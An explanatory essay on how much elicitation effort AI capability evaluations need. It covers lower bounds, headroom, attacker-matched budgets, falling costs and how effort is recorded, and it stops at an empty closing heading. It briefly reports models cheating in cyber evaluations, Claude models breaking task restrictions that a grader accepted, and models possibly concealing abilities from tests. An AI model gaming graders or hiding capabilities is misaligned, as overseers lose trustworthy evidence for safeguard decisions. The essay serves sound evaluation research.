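# How much elicitation effort an AI capability evaluation needs, and when to stop

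## What elicitation is and why someone must decide when to stop

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and governments run these tests to decide, among other things, whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. The score depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the work an evaluator puts into getting the model to perform well. Nobody has settled how much elicitation a test needs, and an evaluator who stops after a day may report a far lower score for the same model than one who stops after a month.

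Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks and a new model solves 42 of them. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 50%. Two weeks remain before release, and the evaluator could still try clearer instructions, a debugging tool that the model lacked, or a larger computing allowance. The model might then solve no more tasks, three more, or a dozen more, and the evaluator cannot know which in advance. Only a gain of eight or more would change what the developer has to do.

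Real results do fall this close to a threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report published with the model), Anthropic reported that the model solved 21 of 45 hard software problems, against a threshold of more than 50%. Two more solved problems would have put it over. On a suite of AI research tasks, the same model scored 0.604. Below 0.6, Anthropic could have confidently ruled out that the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Because the score was above that threshold, the company relied partly on a survey of 18 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model had reached that level. A slightly worse prompt might have lowered the score enough for Anthropic to rule out the capability on the score alone.

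### The working vocabulary

*Elicitation* is the work done after training to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists typical techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. Fine-tuning, a little further training on chosen examples, also counts. In the hacking example, the instruction to test each exploit before submitting it is elicitation. *Elicitation effort* is the staff time, compute, money and rounds of revision that go into this work.

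A *scaffold* is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act repeatedly. A minimal scaffold passes the model's command to a terminal, returns the output, and repeats until the model submits an answer. The *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model may read and write during one attempt. For some time, AISI capped its hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each.

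Evaluators try out improvements on a *development set* of tasks and measure the result on a separate *test set*, because a prompt tuned on the test tasks will fit their quirks and inflate the score. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, says that it chooses a scaffold and repairs obvious faults on a small development set, then starts six runs of every task in a larger test set. The 100 hacking tasks above are a test set, so the evaluator should spend the two extra weeks on other tasks before running the 100 again.

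*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task one time in ten, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@30 is about 96%. Anthropic used pass@30 for its hacking tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Whether pass@30 is a fair measure depends on how the model is used. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can try thirty times, but someone following a model's medical advice can't keep retrying in this way.

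The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR fits a curve of the model's success probability against the time human experts needed, and finds where it crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that was at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. The 50% rate applies across tasks of that length, not to each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

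### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can break into that server. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general point that success on a task conclusively establishes the ability, so the abilities a test has demonstrated are a lower bound on what the model can do.

Failure is much weaker evidence, because so many things can cause it. METR's example guidelines for elicitation describe agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, models that refuse on ethical grounds, and agents that submit an unchecked answer with most of their token budget left. A small fix removes each of these problems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may run out of budget before it finishes, and compares the usual practice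 to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. An unknown share of the hacking evaluator's 58 failures had causes like these.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an account from earlier philosophical work, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A test score measures performance, and elicitation is an attempt to raise performance to the level of the system's competence.

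The lower bound holds only when the model succeeds without cheating, though, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Harder elicitation can make cheating worse. Anthropic used a scaffold that repeatedly prompted the model to look for further improvements. On two variants of a code-optimisation task, the scaffold often led Claude models to break the task's restrictions in ways that the automatic grader accepted. The scores therefore measured both skill and willingness to ignore instructions, and Anthropic stopped treating those variants as reliable.

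The score also has sampling error. If the 100 hacking tasks are treated as a sample of hacking tasks in general, 42 successes give a standard error of about 5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 52%. That interval reaches the threshold even before accounting for weak elicitation. Adding tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for a missing tool or a bad prompt, which lower the score on every task they affect.

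There is nothing comparable for the upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, since a model that conceals an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. In the paper's framework, eliciting a concealing model harder does not help, but using a more discerning evaluator can. Most day-to-day elicitation assumes that the model is not hiding anything. Under that assumption, extra effort gives the evaluator some information about the upper bound but never makes it certain.

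### "Full capability" has no natural end point

A model may not have a true score that careful work eventually uncovers. METR (2026) writes the score as a function *s(x)* of expenditure *x*, which may be money, tokens or time. If *s* rises quickly and then flattens at a modest budget, it is reasonable to call the plateau the model's capability, and many evaluators have done so. But METR points out that this quantity is not well defined if the curve never flattens.

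Some curves show little sign of flattening at the budgets people normally use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the token budget per hacking task from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best models' estimated time horizon (at an 80% success rate) from about 2 hours to about 14. The latest models scored higher still with 100 million or more. An evaluator could have stopped at any of these budgets and reported the result as the model's capability.

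Elicitation methods also change after a test ends, so a model's best known score can rise even though the model stays the same. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

So *headroom*, the gap between the score an evaluation obtained and the score that more effort would obtain, means nothing until someone says how much more effort. In METR's notation, the headroom for an additional expenditure Δ is

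h(Δ) = s(x + Δ) − s(x).

A claim about a model's headroom is incomplete unless it specifies both the kind and the amount of effort. For example, another team could check the claim that "this model has eight points of headroom for two engineer-weeks and ten times the tokens". The formula is a simplification, because two weeks of an engineer's time and a larger compute budget may produce very different gains.

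Much confusion about evaluation results comes from running together quantities that this way of writing keeps apart.

| Quantity | In the hacking example | How anyone could know it |
|---|---|---|
| The score obtained | 42% | Run the test |
| The score a stated actor could obtain | What a criminal group with, say, $50,000 and three months would reach | Imitate that group's effort, or estimate from less |
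| The best score any method could obtain | At least 42%, if the successes are honest | No known procedure |

The best possible score is never below the other two, but the score obtained may be higher or lower than the actor's score. A well-funded laboratory may get more out of a model than a lone amateur would, in which case 42% overstates the danger from amateurs. The same 42% may be far too low for a state intelligence service. McFadyen and colleagues make a related point that results at high compute budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show what poorer actors could.

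Safeguards exist because of what someone might do with a model, so the actor's score is usually the one that matters. It is also the target in METR's guidelines, which define it as the capability likely to be accessible "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". But thresholds tend to refer to the score obtained. Anthropic's threshold for the 45 software problems, for example, was a pass rate above 50% in its own tests, averaged over ten trials. A developer can allow for the difference by setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin, as Anthropic says it did with its 0.6 threshold. How wide the margin should be depends on the headroom, which in turn depends on the elicitation effort.

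### Who decides, and what each mistake costs

Developers are the first to decide when to stop because they have the model before anyone else. They can also fine-tune it, and a result above the threshold may mean a delay or expensive security work for them. An evaluator inside the company therefore has some reason to stop at 42%, even if they mean well.

Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI have less to lose from a high score and usually have less time. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR gives limited capacity as a reason for the gaps in its coverage. Spending two more weeks on one model may mean not testing another.

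Regulators mostly read about elicitation that others have done. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The code also requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers. Someone at the AI Office who reads "42%" has to judge whether the elicitation behind it was enough, often with little information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models at the time. Three described techniques, and the other five were marked "Not Mentioned". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model made without elicitation details applies only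 to the configuration tested.

An evaluator who stops too early will report that a model can't do something it can. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million would have reported that every model failed, which would have been accurate but misleading. In the hacking example, this mistake would lead the developer to release a model without safeguards that its policy calls for.

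The opposite mistake is to keep eliciting because the next improvement might be the one that matters. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard cost about $40,000 for a single pass over nine models and nine benchmarks. Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On one set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

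A larger token budget may not help much, even when a model often runs out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

Too much elicitation wastes money, and when staff and time are scarce, it can also cause evaluators to miss a danger. If a team spends two weeks raising a model's hacking score from 42% to 43%, nobody tests the same model on biology during that time.

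The evaluator with the 42% result can start by choosing whose effort to match, because that determines which score the evaluator is trying to estimate. The next step is to record honestly how much effort has gone in so far and check how much comparable models have gained from more compute and from better prompts and scaffolds. Those gains have to come from similar tasks, because short knowledge questions and long hacking tasks respond differently. If the score has stopped rising, the evaluator has to find out whether the model or the test set-up is responsible, then estimate how much capability remains unseen and, where possible, let another team try to beat the score. The decision to stop is easier to defend if the evaluator wrote down the condition for stopping before seeing the 42%.

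## Choosing whose effort the evaluation should match

The most common view is that evaluators should put as much effort into elicitation as the people they stand in for could. If the developer worries about criminals, the evaluator should work on the model about as hard and as skilfully as criminals would. This gives the evaluator a reason to stop, since attackers are unlikely to get performance from the model that takes more effort than any of them would put in.

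The evaluator with the 42% result then has to express the criminals' effort in engineer-weeks and dollars. The steps are simple, but most of the inputs are guesses.

### From a named actor to a budget

The evaluator first chooses an actor and describes it narrowly enough to estimate the actor's resources. "Malicious users" is too broad. The estimate covers skill, labour, money, computing hardware, time, and access to the model. Access can matter as much as money. Someone using a public product runs into refusals and account bans. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) removes some of these obstacles, and having the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) removes all of them.

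One accounting step is easy to miss. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, separate the compute an attacker spends on improving an agent beforehand from the compute spent while the agent works on a target. The attacker can pay for the preparation once and reuse it. If preparation costs *D* and each target costs *b*, an attacker with *m* targets spends

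D + m·b.

An evaluator who gives each of *n* test tasks the same treatment spends

D + n·b.

An evaluator with 100 tasks may need far more total effort than an attacker with a handful of targets, even though the effort per target is the same.

The table applies this to three actors. All the figures in it are illustrative assumptions.

| | Lone novice | Skilled criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
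| Skill | Can install and use a commercial AI agent | Two programmers with hacking experience | Fifty specialists, some in machine learning |
| Labour | 40 hours | 13 person-weeks | 100 person-years |
| Money for models and compute | $200 | $50,000, of which $10,000 is for preparation | $100 million |
| Hardware | A laptop | Rented by the hour | Its own data centre |
| Access | Public product and a jailbreak | Paid accounts and a jailbreak | Possibly the weights |
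| Time | One month | Three months | Two years |
| Spending per target | $20 | $2,000 | No practical limit |
| Evaluator's cost for 100 tasks | $2,000 and about two days' work | $210,000 and 13 engineer-weeks | Out of reach |

A novice's effort is easy to imitate, but an evaluator who knows how to hack will tend to put that knowledge into the prompts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, avoided this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) by keeping meaningful hacking knowledge out of their prompts. Their paper followed up an earlier RAND study in which people attempted capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system) with the help of August 2025 chatbots. The help made no statistically significant difference. Almost none of the participants, including those with some background in cybersecurity,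 solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they had.

For the follow-up, the RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They stepped in only when a process hung. The models solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. On that evidence, $20 per target is a generous allowance for a novice, at least on challenges of this kind.

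The RAND comparison changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each. This hardly matters for setting a novice's elicitation budget, because a novice who installs a commercial agent gets all the engineering its developer put into it. An evaluator who tests a model without a scaffold or tools, on the grounds that novices don't build scaffolds, will underestimate what novices can do.

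The RAND result is a limited measure of what real novices could do. Researchers typed the prompts, and Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would still find the agent daunting to install. No defender was watching the target systems. The researchers also saw one model build on progress that another model had left on a target, which saved time and money. An evaluator who doesn't reset the test servers between runs may credit a model with another model's work.

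Matching the criminal group's effort costs the evaluator more than the group would spend, because the group attacks 20 targets for $40,000 while the evaluator has 100 tasks to run at $2,000 each. Rerunning only the 58 tasks that the model failed cuts the cost of those runs from $200,000 to at most $116,000. This is fair if the criminals need only one genuine success per task. Testing on a random 20 tasks would reduce the total to the group's own $50,000, but it would raise the standard error from about 5 percentage points to about 11.

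Labour is harder to find than money. The evaluator has two weeks left, so 13 engineer-weeks would take six or seven engineers working in parallel. These engineers would also learn less from one another's failures than two people who spend three months on the problem.

The evaluator can't match a state's effort on any realistic budget. A hundred person-years is about 4,600 working weeks, and the evaluator has one engineer for two weeks. The evaluator can reasonably conclude only that a state would do at least as well as the evaluator did. A developer seriously worried about states has to decide on other grounds, for instance by assuming the model has the capability. States also already employ skilled hackers, so a model that scores high may add less to what they can do than to what a novice can do.

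It makes sense to start with the actor with the smallest budget. If the model scores above 50% on a novice's budget, the developer must add the extra safeguards, and the evaluator doesn't need to match the criminal group's effort. The evaluator needs to move to the next column only if the model scores below the threshold.

### When the actor has the weights

An elicitation budget based on people who use the developer's service doesn't apply to people who have their own copy of the model. The developer can't monitor a copy or ban anyone from using it. Whoever holds the copy can fine-tune it, which can remove refusals and add skill. And because the developer can't take the copy back, an attacker can keep working on it indefinitely.

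The evaluator can still name who might use stolen weights, namely the thief and anyone the thief might sell to. Who could steal them depends on the developer's security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all developers take precautions against opportunistic theft once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new kinds, it recommends security that would stop even well-resourced thieves. The evaluator can leave fine-tuning out of a criminal group's budget if only a state could steal the weights, but has to include it, along with the cost of the hardware to run the model, if the group could steal them itself.

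When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, than through theft. So even the novice's test should run on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise the evaluator measures the refusals as well as the capability, and the score will be too low once someone publishes a jailbreak.

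Open release is the hardest case because there is no single actor to match. A novice can download a scaffold and a version of the model that an expert has already fine-tuned, so the novice's effective effort includes the expert's. The relevant score is the best that anyone will reach and share while people use the model. Wei and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated models fine-tuned within a specified amount of compute as derivatives of the original, subject to the same rules. A compute limit like this gives evaluators a figure to test against, although people who download a model can exceed it.

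### What companies and the EU have committed to

Anthropic has tried both a fixed number and an adversary-matched rule. Its 2023 policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 it replaced these with general requirements, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. One of the new requirements was to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December 2026, doesn't include that requirement. In it, Anthropic makes a looser promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, with capability evaluations as one example.

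An outsider could check the 1% rule, but it had little to do with attackers. If the 1% is a share of training compute, it comes to $1 million for a $100 million training run, which is 20 times the criminal group's whole budget in the table and a hundredth of the state's.

Anthropic's capability thresholds still describe attackers. One covers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and another covers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A separate set of recommendations covers users backed by top-tier states. These descriptions are specific enough to base a budget on, so it is a little odd that there is no elicitation requirement.

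Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and that was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures that help against a baseline without generative AI. An evaluator could read "low to medium resourced" as either of the first two columns in the table, whose budgets differ by a factor of 250.

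OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which the company regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This threshold is more about the model than the attacker, and it sets no limit on the tools, which points towards using the best elicitation available. The wording may change soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

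The EU's code of practice comes closest to the adversary-matching rule because it requires evaluations to match the elicitation effort of potential misusers. A template framework from METR (2025) instead sets the standard at state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, which exceed what a novice could do but may fall short of what a state with its own researchers could do.

None of this is easy to enforce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the reviewers found many commitments too vague for an outsider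 to tell whether the company had kept them. A commitment to "match the expected efforts of potential adversaries" is also too vague to check unless the company publishes who the adversaries are and what it assumes they can spend.

### What eight GPU-hours bought

Wei and colleagues ran an early test of what an attacker could gain from a fixed and deliberately small budget of 8 GPU-hours on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is $24. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, on tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. After removing ten unsolvable tasks from a set of 100, they used 54 for development and kept 36 for the test. They allowed no help from stronger models or outside information.

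Within that budget, the agent's success rate on the test set rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A 40% relative gain would raise a score from 20% to 28%, or from 50% to 70%. In the hacking example, it would raise the score from 42% to about 59%, and a 19% relative gain would be enough to reach the threshold.

Applying the 40% directly to a current frontier model would be a mistake, because the tasks were easy by professional standards and the model is much weaker than the best ones of 2026. There were also only 36 tasks, so each one is worth almost 3 percentage points, and the standard error on a score can be as large as 8 points. The returns also diminished when the researchers gave agents more compute during the attack itself. Still, the experiment establishes that a capability test can miss a large gain that costs very little. According to Wei and colleagues, earlier tests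 by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK and US government institutes had allowed agents repeated attempts but hadn't used compute to improve the agents first.

The result also suggests that money is a poor way to separate weak attackers from strong ones. The novice in the table could afford those 8 GPU-hours eight times over but lacks the knowledge to use them well. An evaluator who sets a budget only in dollars will miss this difference in knowledge.

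### What a matched budget misses

An evaluator who imitates one criminal group has imitated one of many. Suppose 100 groups work independently and each has a 2% chance of finding a technique that sharply raises the model's score. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Once that group sells or publishes the technique, the other 99 have it too. Academics and hobbyists also search for techniques, and they usually publish what they find. An evaluator can match the effort of any one of these groups and still miss what the whole community will find within a year. Automation may narrow this gap in some areas. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it met its goal of having an in-house system that finds at least as many ways around certain safeguards as hundreds of outside participants do, though this tests safeguards rather than capability.

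Attackers can also keep trying for longer than a company's own staff. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a bad actor may put in much more effort than Google DeepMind's staff do, so the staff's failure to cause harm with a model in a test doesn't show that an outsider would fail too. When Google DeepMind tests its safeguards, it therefore gives the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work or a weakened version to attack.

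An evaluator measuring capability can likewise make up for having less time by using advantages that most attackers lack. The developer can provide a model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it, and advice from the engineers who trained it. However, there is no established way to estimate how much attacker time each advantage makes up for.

One way to express the trade is quality-weighted effort, in which an hour of skilled work counts for more than an hour of unskilled work. If the evaluator's engineers were three times as productive at elicitation as the criminals, the group's 13 person-weeks would shrink to a little over four engineer-weeks. That is still twice what a single engineer has left before the release, and the factor of three is a guess. (Choosing the units is a problem in its own right.)

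Shah and colleagues think that requiring evaluators to exceed the attacker's quality-weighted effort is probably too conservative, and they treat the right amount as an open question. One reason to agree is that criminals spend much of their time on things other than elicitation, such as choosing victims and collecting the money. Another is that, if returns diminish, the last third of an attacker's effort may add very little to the score. But an attacker who is making money can reinvest it, and then the original estimate of their budget was too low. An evaluator can't determine from these considerations whether half the attacker's effort would be enough, or a tenth.

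### How falling prices date a budget

Even a well-judged budget goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves roughly every three months. An actor who has a budget *B* today can, after *t* years, buy results that would cost

B × 13^t

at today's prices. The criminal group's $50,000 would buy what now costs $180,000 after six months, and what now costs $650,000 after a year.

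Falling costs also move capabilities from one column of the table to the next. At the same rate of decline, an attack that costs the criminal group $2,000 per target today would cost about $154 in a year and $12 in two. It would come within the novice's $20 limit after about 22 months, if money were the only obstacle.

An evaluator should therefore match the budget the actor will effectively have at the end of the period the result has to cover, not today's. If the developer will rely on the result for six months, the allowance for the criminal group rises from $2,000 to about $7,200 per target. Rerunning the 58 failed tasks could then cost as much as $420,000.

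That figure is probably too high for a decision about a single model. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a score, which is often to use a newer model. Someone who sticks with the model under test gains only from lower prices for that model and better ways of using it, and those gains may be much smaller. The full 13-fold rate is better suited to estimating how soon anyone will be able to reach this score with any model. A regulator may care most about that, but a developer deciding on safeguards for one release should use a lower rate. The rate for hacking tasks could also differ from the rate across benchmarks.

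The two RAND studies suggest how quickly a judgement about novices can go out of date. The chatbots in the first study dated from August 2025, and Sperisen and colleagues say their new findings reflect capabilities in April 2026. In those eight months, challenges that had defeated almost everyone in eight hours became solvable in less than one hour. By April 2026, a "novice" budget based on the first study would no longer have matched what novices could do.

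### Re-testing and extrapolating

The usual response to these problems is to test again. Each result then only has to hold until the next test, so it needs a smaller allowance for falling prices. At Epoch's rate, the multiplier is 13 for yearly tests, 3.6 for tests every six months and 1.9 for tests every three months. The next test also includes new techniques from the research community.

Frequent testing can make evaluations less thorough. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic repeated its comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements in elicitation. It lengthened this to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over developing better methods. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. Retesting an unchanged model is still worthwhile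 because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a better scaffold can make new safeguards necessary.

An early answer should stay provisional, as OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so, and the designation brought stronger safeguards.

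Re-testing helps only if the developer can still act on the result. If the model is behind a paid service, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access. If the weights have been openly released, a bad result a year later is useful to defenders but comes too late to change the release decision. A developer planning an open release therefore has to account for years of outside effort in a single evaluation before release.

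The other reply is to spend less than the actor would and extrapolate. Suppose the hacking evaluator got 42% while spending $20 per task. Giving the 58 failed tasks $200 each costs at most $11,600. If the model then solves four more, the score rises to 46%. If every tenfold increase adds four points, the criminal group's $2,000 per target would yield 50%, which is the threshold. This estimate would cost about a tenth as much as running the failed tasks at $2,000 each.

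But the estimate is based on four newly solved tasks, and luck could easily have made that two or seven. The projection counts that gain twice, once for each tenfold increase, so the projected score could have been anywhere from 46% to 56%, even if the straight-line assumption holds. A safety margin could cover this uncertainty, but it might lead to unnecessary safeguards. The evaluator could also check the projection by running a random 20 of the 54 remaining failures at the full $2,000 each, for a total of $40,000. But if exactly four of the 54 are solvable at that price, just enough to reach the threshold, the sample will miss all four about one time in seven.

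## Measuring and reporting how much effort was spent

The hacking evaluator can't claim to have matched a criminal group's 13 person-weeks and $2,000 per target without recording what the evaluation used. Evaluators can record effort in at least seven units: engineer-hours, calendar time, revisions, tokens, attempts, GPU-hours and dollars. Each leaves something out, so a report that gives only one can make a weak attempt look thorough.

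### People's time

Engineer-hours measure skilled labour, but two people can differ in productivity by far more than the factor of three assumed earlier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of a piece of METR's software to make the same repairs. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were experienced professionals, but they didn't know the code. An engineer who built the scaffold for a model's predecessor has a similar advantage over a newcomer, so a report of engineer-hours needs to include who worked them and what existing work they could build on.

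Estimates of effort made afterwards are unreliable. METR (2026) asked two contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible, how long six of their improvements had taken. It also had an AI model estimate the hours from the code and related discussion. The AI's total was about 37% lower than the contributors' total. For one small patch, it estimated 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed, which leave little trace in the finished code. Failed prompts and scaffolds also leave little trace, so evaluators should log their hours as they work.

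AI agents now do part of the engineering, which makes hours even harder to interpret. An engineer who gives a coding agent five ideas for a scaffold may log one hour for what used to be a week's work. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of around twofold in one study and fourfold in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and notes that both sources include strong cautions about these figures. Multiplying the hours by either figure would hide a guess in the total, so it is better to report human hours and spending on the agent separately.

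Calendar time limits how many times a team can use one result to plan the next attempt, but it doesn't show how many people or machines worked in parallel. "Two weeks of elicitation" may mean one engineer or ten. When METR gave its NanoGPT agents tools for running experiments in parallel, the agents used inference compute roughly twice as fast, so five days with those tools were not equivalent to five days without them.

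A revision is one change to the prompt, tools or scaffold, followed by a new run on the development set. The number of revisions shows how many chances the evaluator had to learn from failures and to overfit the development tasks. But revisions vary greatly in size. In one NanoGPT run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants of the training code, most of them permutations of a few settings, and made training about 1% faster. An evaluator could report hundreds of such revisions after trying only three or four ideas. A log of what each revision changed and how the score responded is more informative than the count.

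### What the model used

Tokens measure how much work the model was allowed to do, if everyone counts them the same way. Published evaluations set their limits in output tokens, turns or minutes, so McFadyen and colleagues had to convert these to total tokens to compare them. For two software benchmarks that had a time or turn limit instead of a token limit, they checked how many tokens their own runs had used by that limit. Their totals include the tokens the tested model read and generated, including its reasoning, but not those used by the AI judges that graded some of the answers.

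These counts can differ greatly. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns, each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and the scaffold sends the whole history to the model each turn. The run contains 100,000 tokens of new text, but the model has processed about 5 million. A reader who doesn't know which count a report uses could misjudge the effort by a factor of fifty.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The same token budget may give a wordier model far fewer steps on a task, so the reasoning setting belongs in the report. The number of tokens the attempts actually used belongs there too, because many attempts end well short of the limit.

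Readers need the number of attempts per task to interpret pass@k, but an attempt can be a single answer or several days of work. McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts per task under each condition and let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the model was told after every submission whether its answer was correct. Five such attempts give a model far more chances than five single answers, so a report should also state how many submissions each attempt allowed and what feedback followed them.

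GPU-hours are the right unit when an evaluator fine-tunes a model or when the tasks themselves involve training one. They work badly for a model behind a paid service, because the evaluator can't see the hardware. Kwa and colleagues used about 2,000 H100-hours to run their machine-learning research tasks, but could only roughly estimate the models' inference, at the equivalent of 50,000 H100-hours. Counting only the machines that ran the tasks would have left out about 96% of the H100 time.

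### Dollars and a worked cost record

Measuring effort in dollars lets an evaluator add up labour, tokens and hardware and compare the total with an attacker's budget. METR advises that expenditure should ideally cover every cost, including experiments. In most of its NanoGPT runs, experiments on rented GPUs made up 70–90% of the cost, so counting only the model's tokens would have missed most of the spending.

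Dollars are an imperfect measure of effort because prices differ widely between models and, as described earlier, fall over time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists input prices of $15 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dollar figure without a date and a token count soon becomes impossible to interpret. Reports should also make clear whether the figure is what the evaluator paid. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) calculated the cost of each attempt from logged tokens and providers' listed rates, and distinguished that from the amount billed.

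Suppose the hacking evaluator's engineer spends the two remaining weeks improving the scaffold and then runs all 100 tasks five times, with up to 10 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed $150 an hour and $1 per million tokens, the record reads:

- Engineering: 80 hours × $150 = $12,000
- Test runs: 100 tasks × 5 runs × 10 million tokens = 5 billion tokens, or $5,000
- Total: $17,000

This leaves out the tokens that the engineer used while developing the scaffold. Twelve revisions, each tried once on 25 development tasks at the same limit, would use up to 3 billion tokens and add $3,000. The one-off cost is then $15,000, and each attempt costs $10, or $50 per task. In the notation used earlier for an attacker's spending,

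D + n·b = $15,000 + 100 × $50 = $20,000.

The single total is a poor guide to whether the evaluator has matched the effort of either the novice or the criminal group. The evaluator's $50 per task is more than the novice's $20 per target but a fortieth of the criminal group's $2,000. The evaluator's 80 hours are about 15% of the group's 13 person-weeks. Another evaluator could spend the same $20,000 entirely on tokens, without changing the scaffold, and would learn something quite different about the model.

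The split also matters when an evaluator tests several models. Running a second model on the finished scaffold adds only $5,000, although $15,000 of earlier work contributes to that model's score. The earlier work may also suit the second model less well. Kwa and colleagues used a basic scaffold for most of their models but needed different ones for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, which seemed to struggle with tools and feedback from their environment. An evaluator who reuses a scaffold should therefore report its original cost and the model it was built for.

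### Compute-equivalent gain

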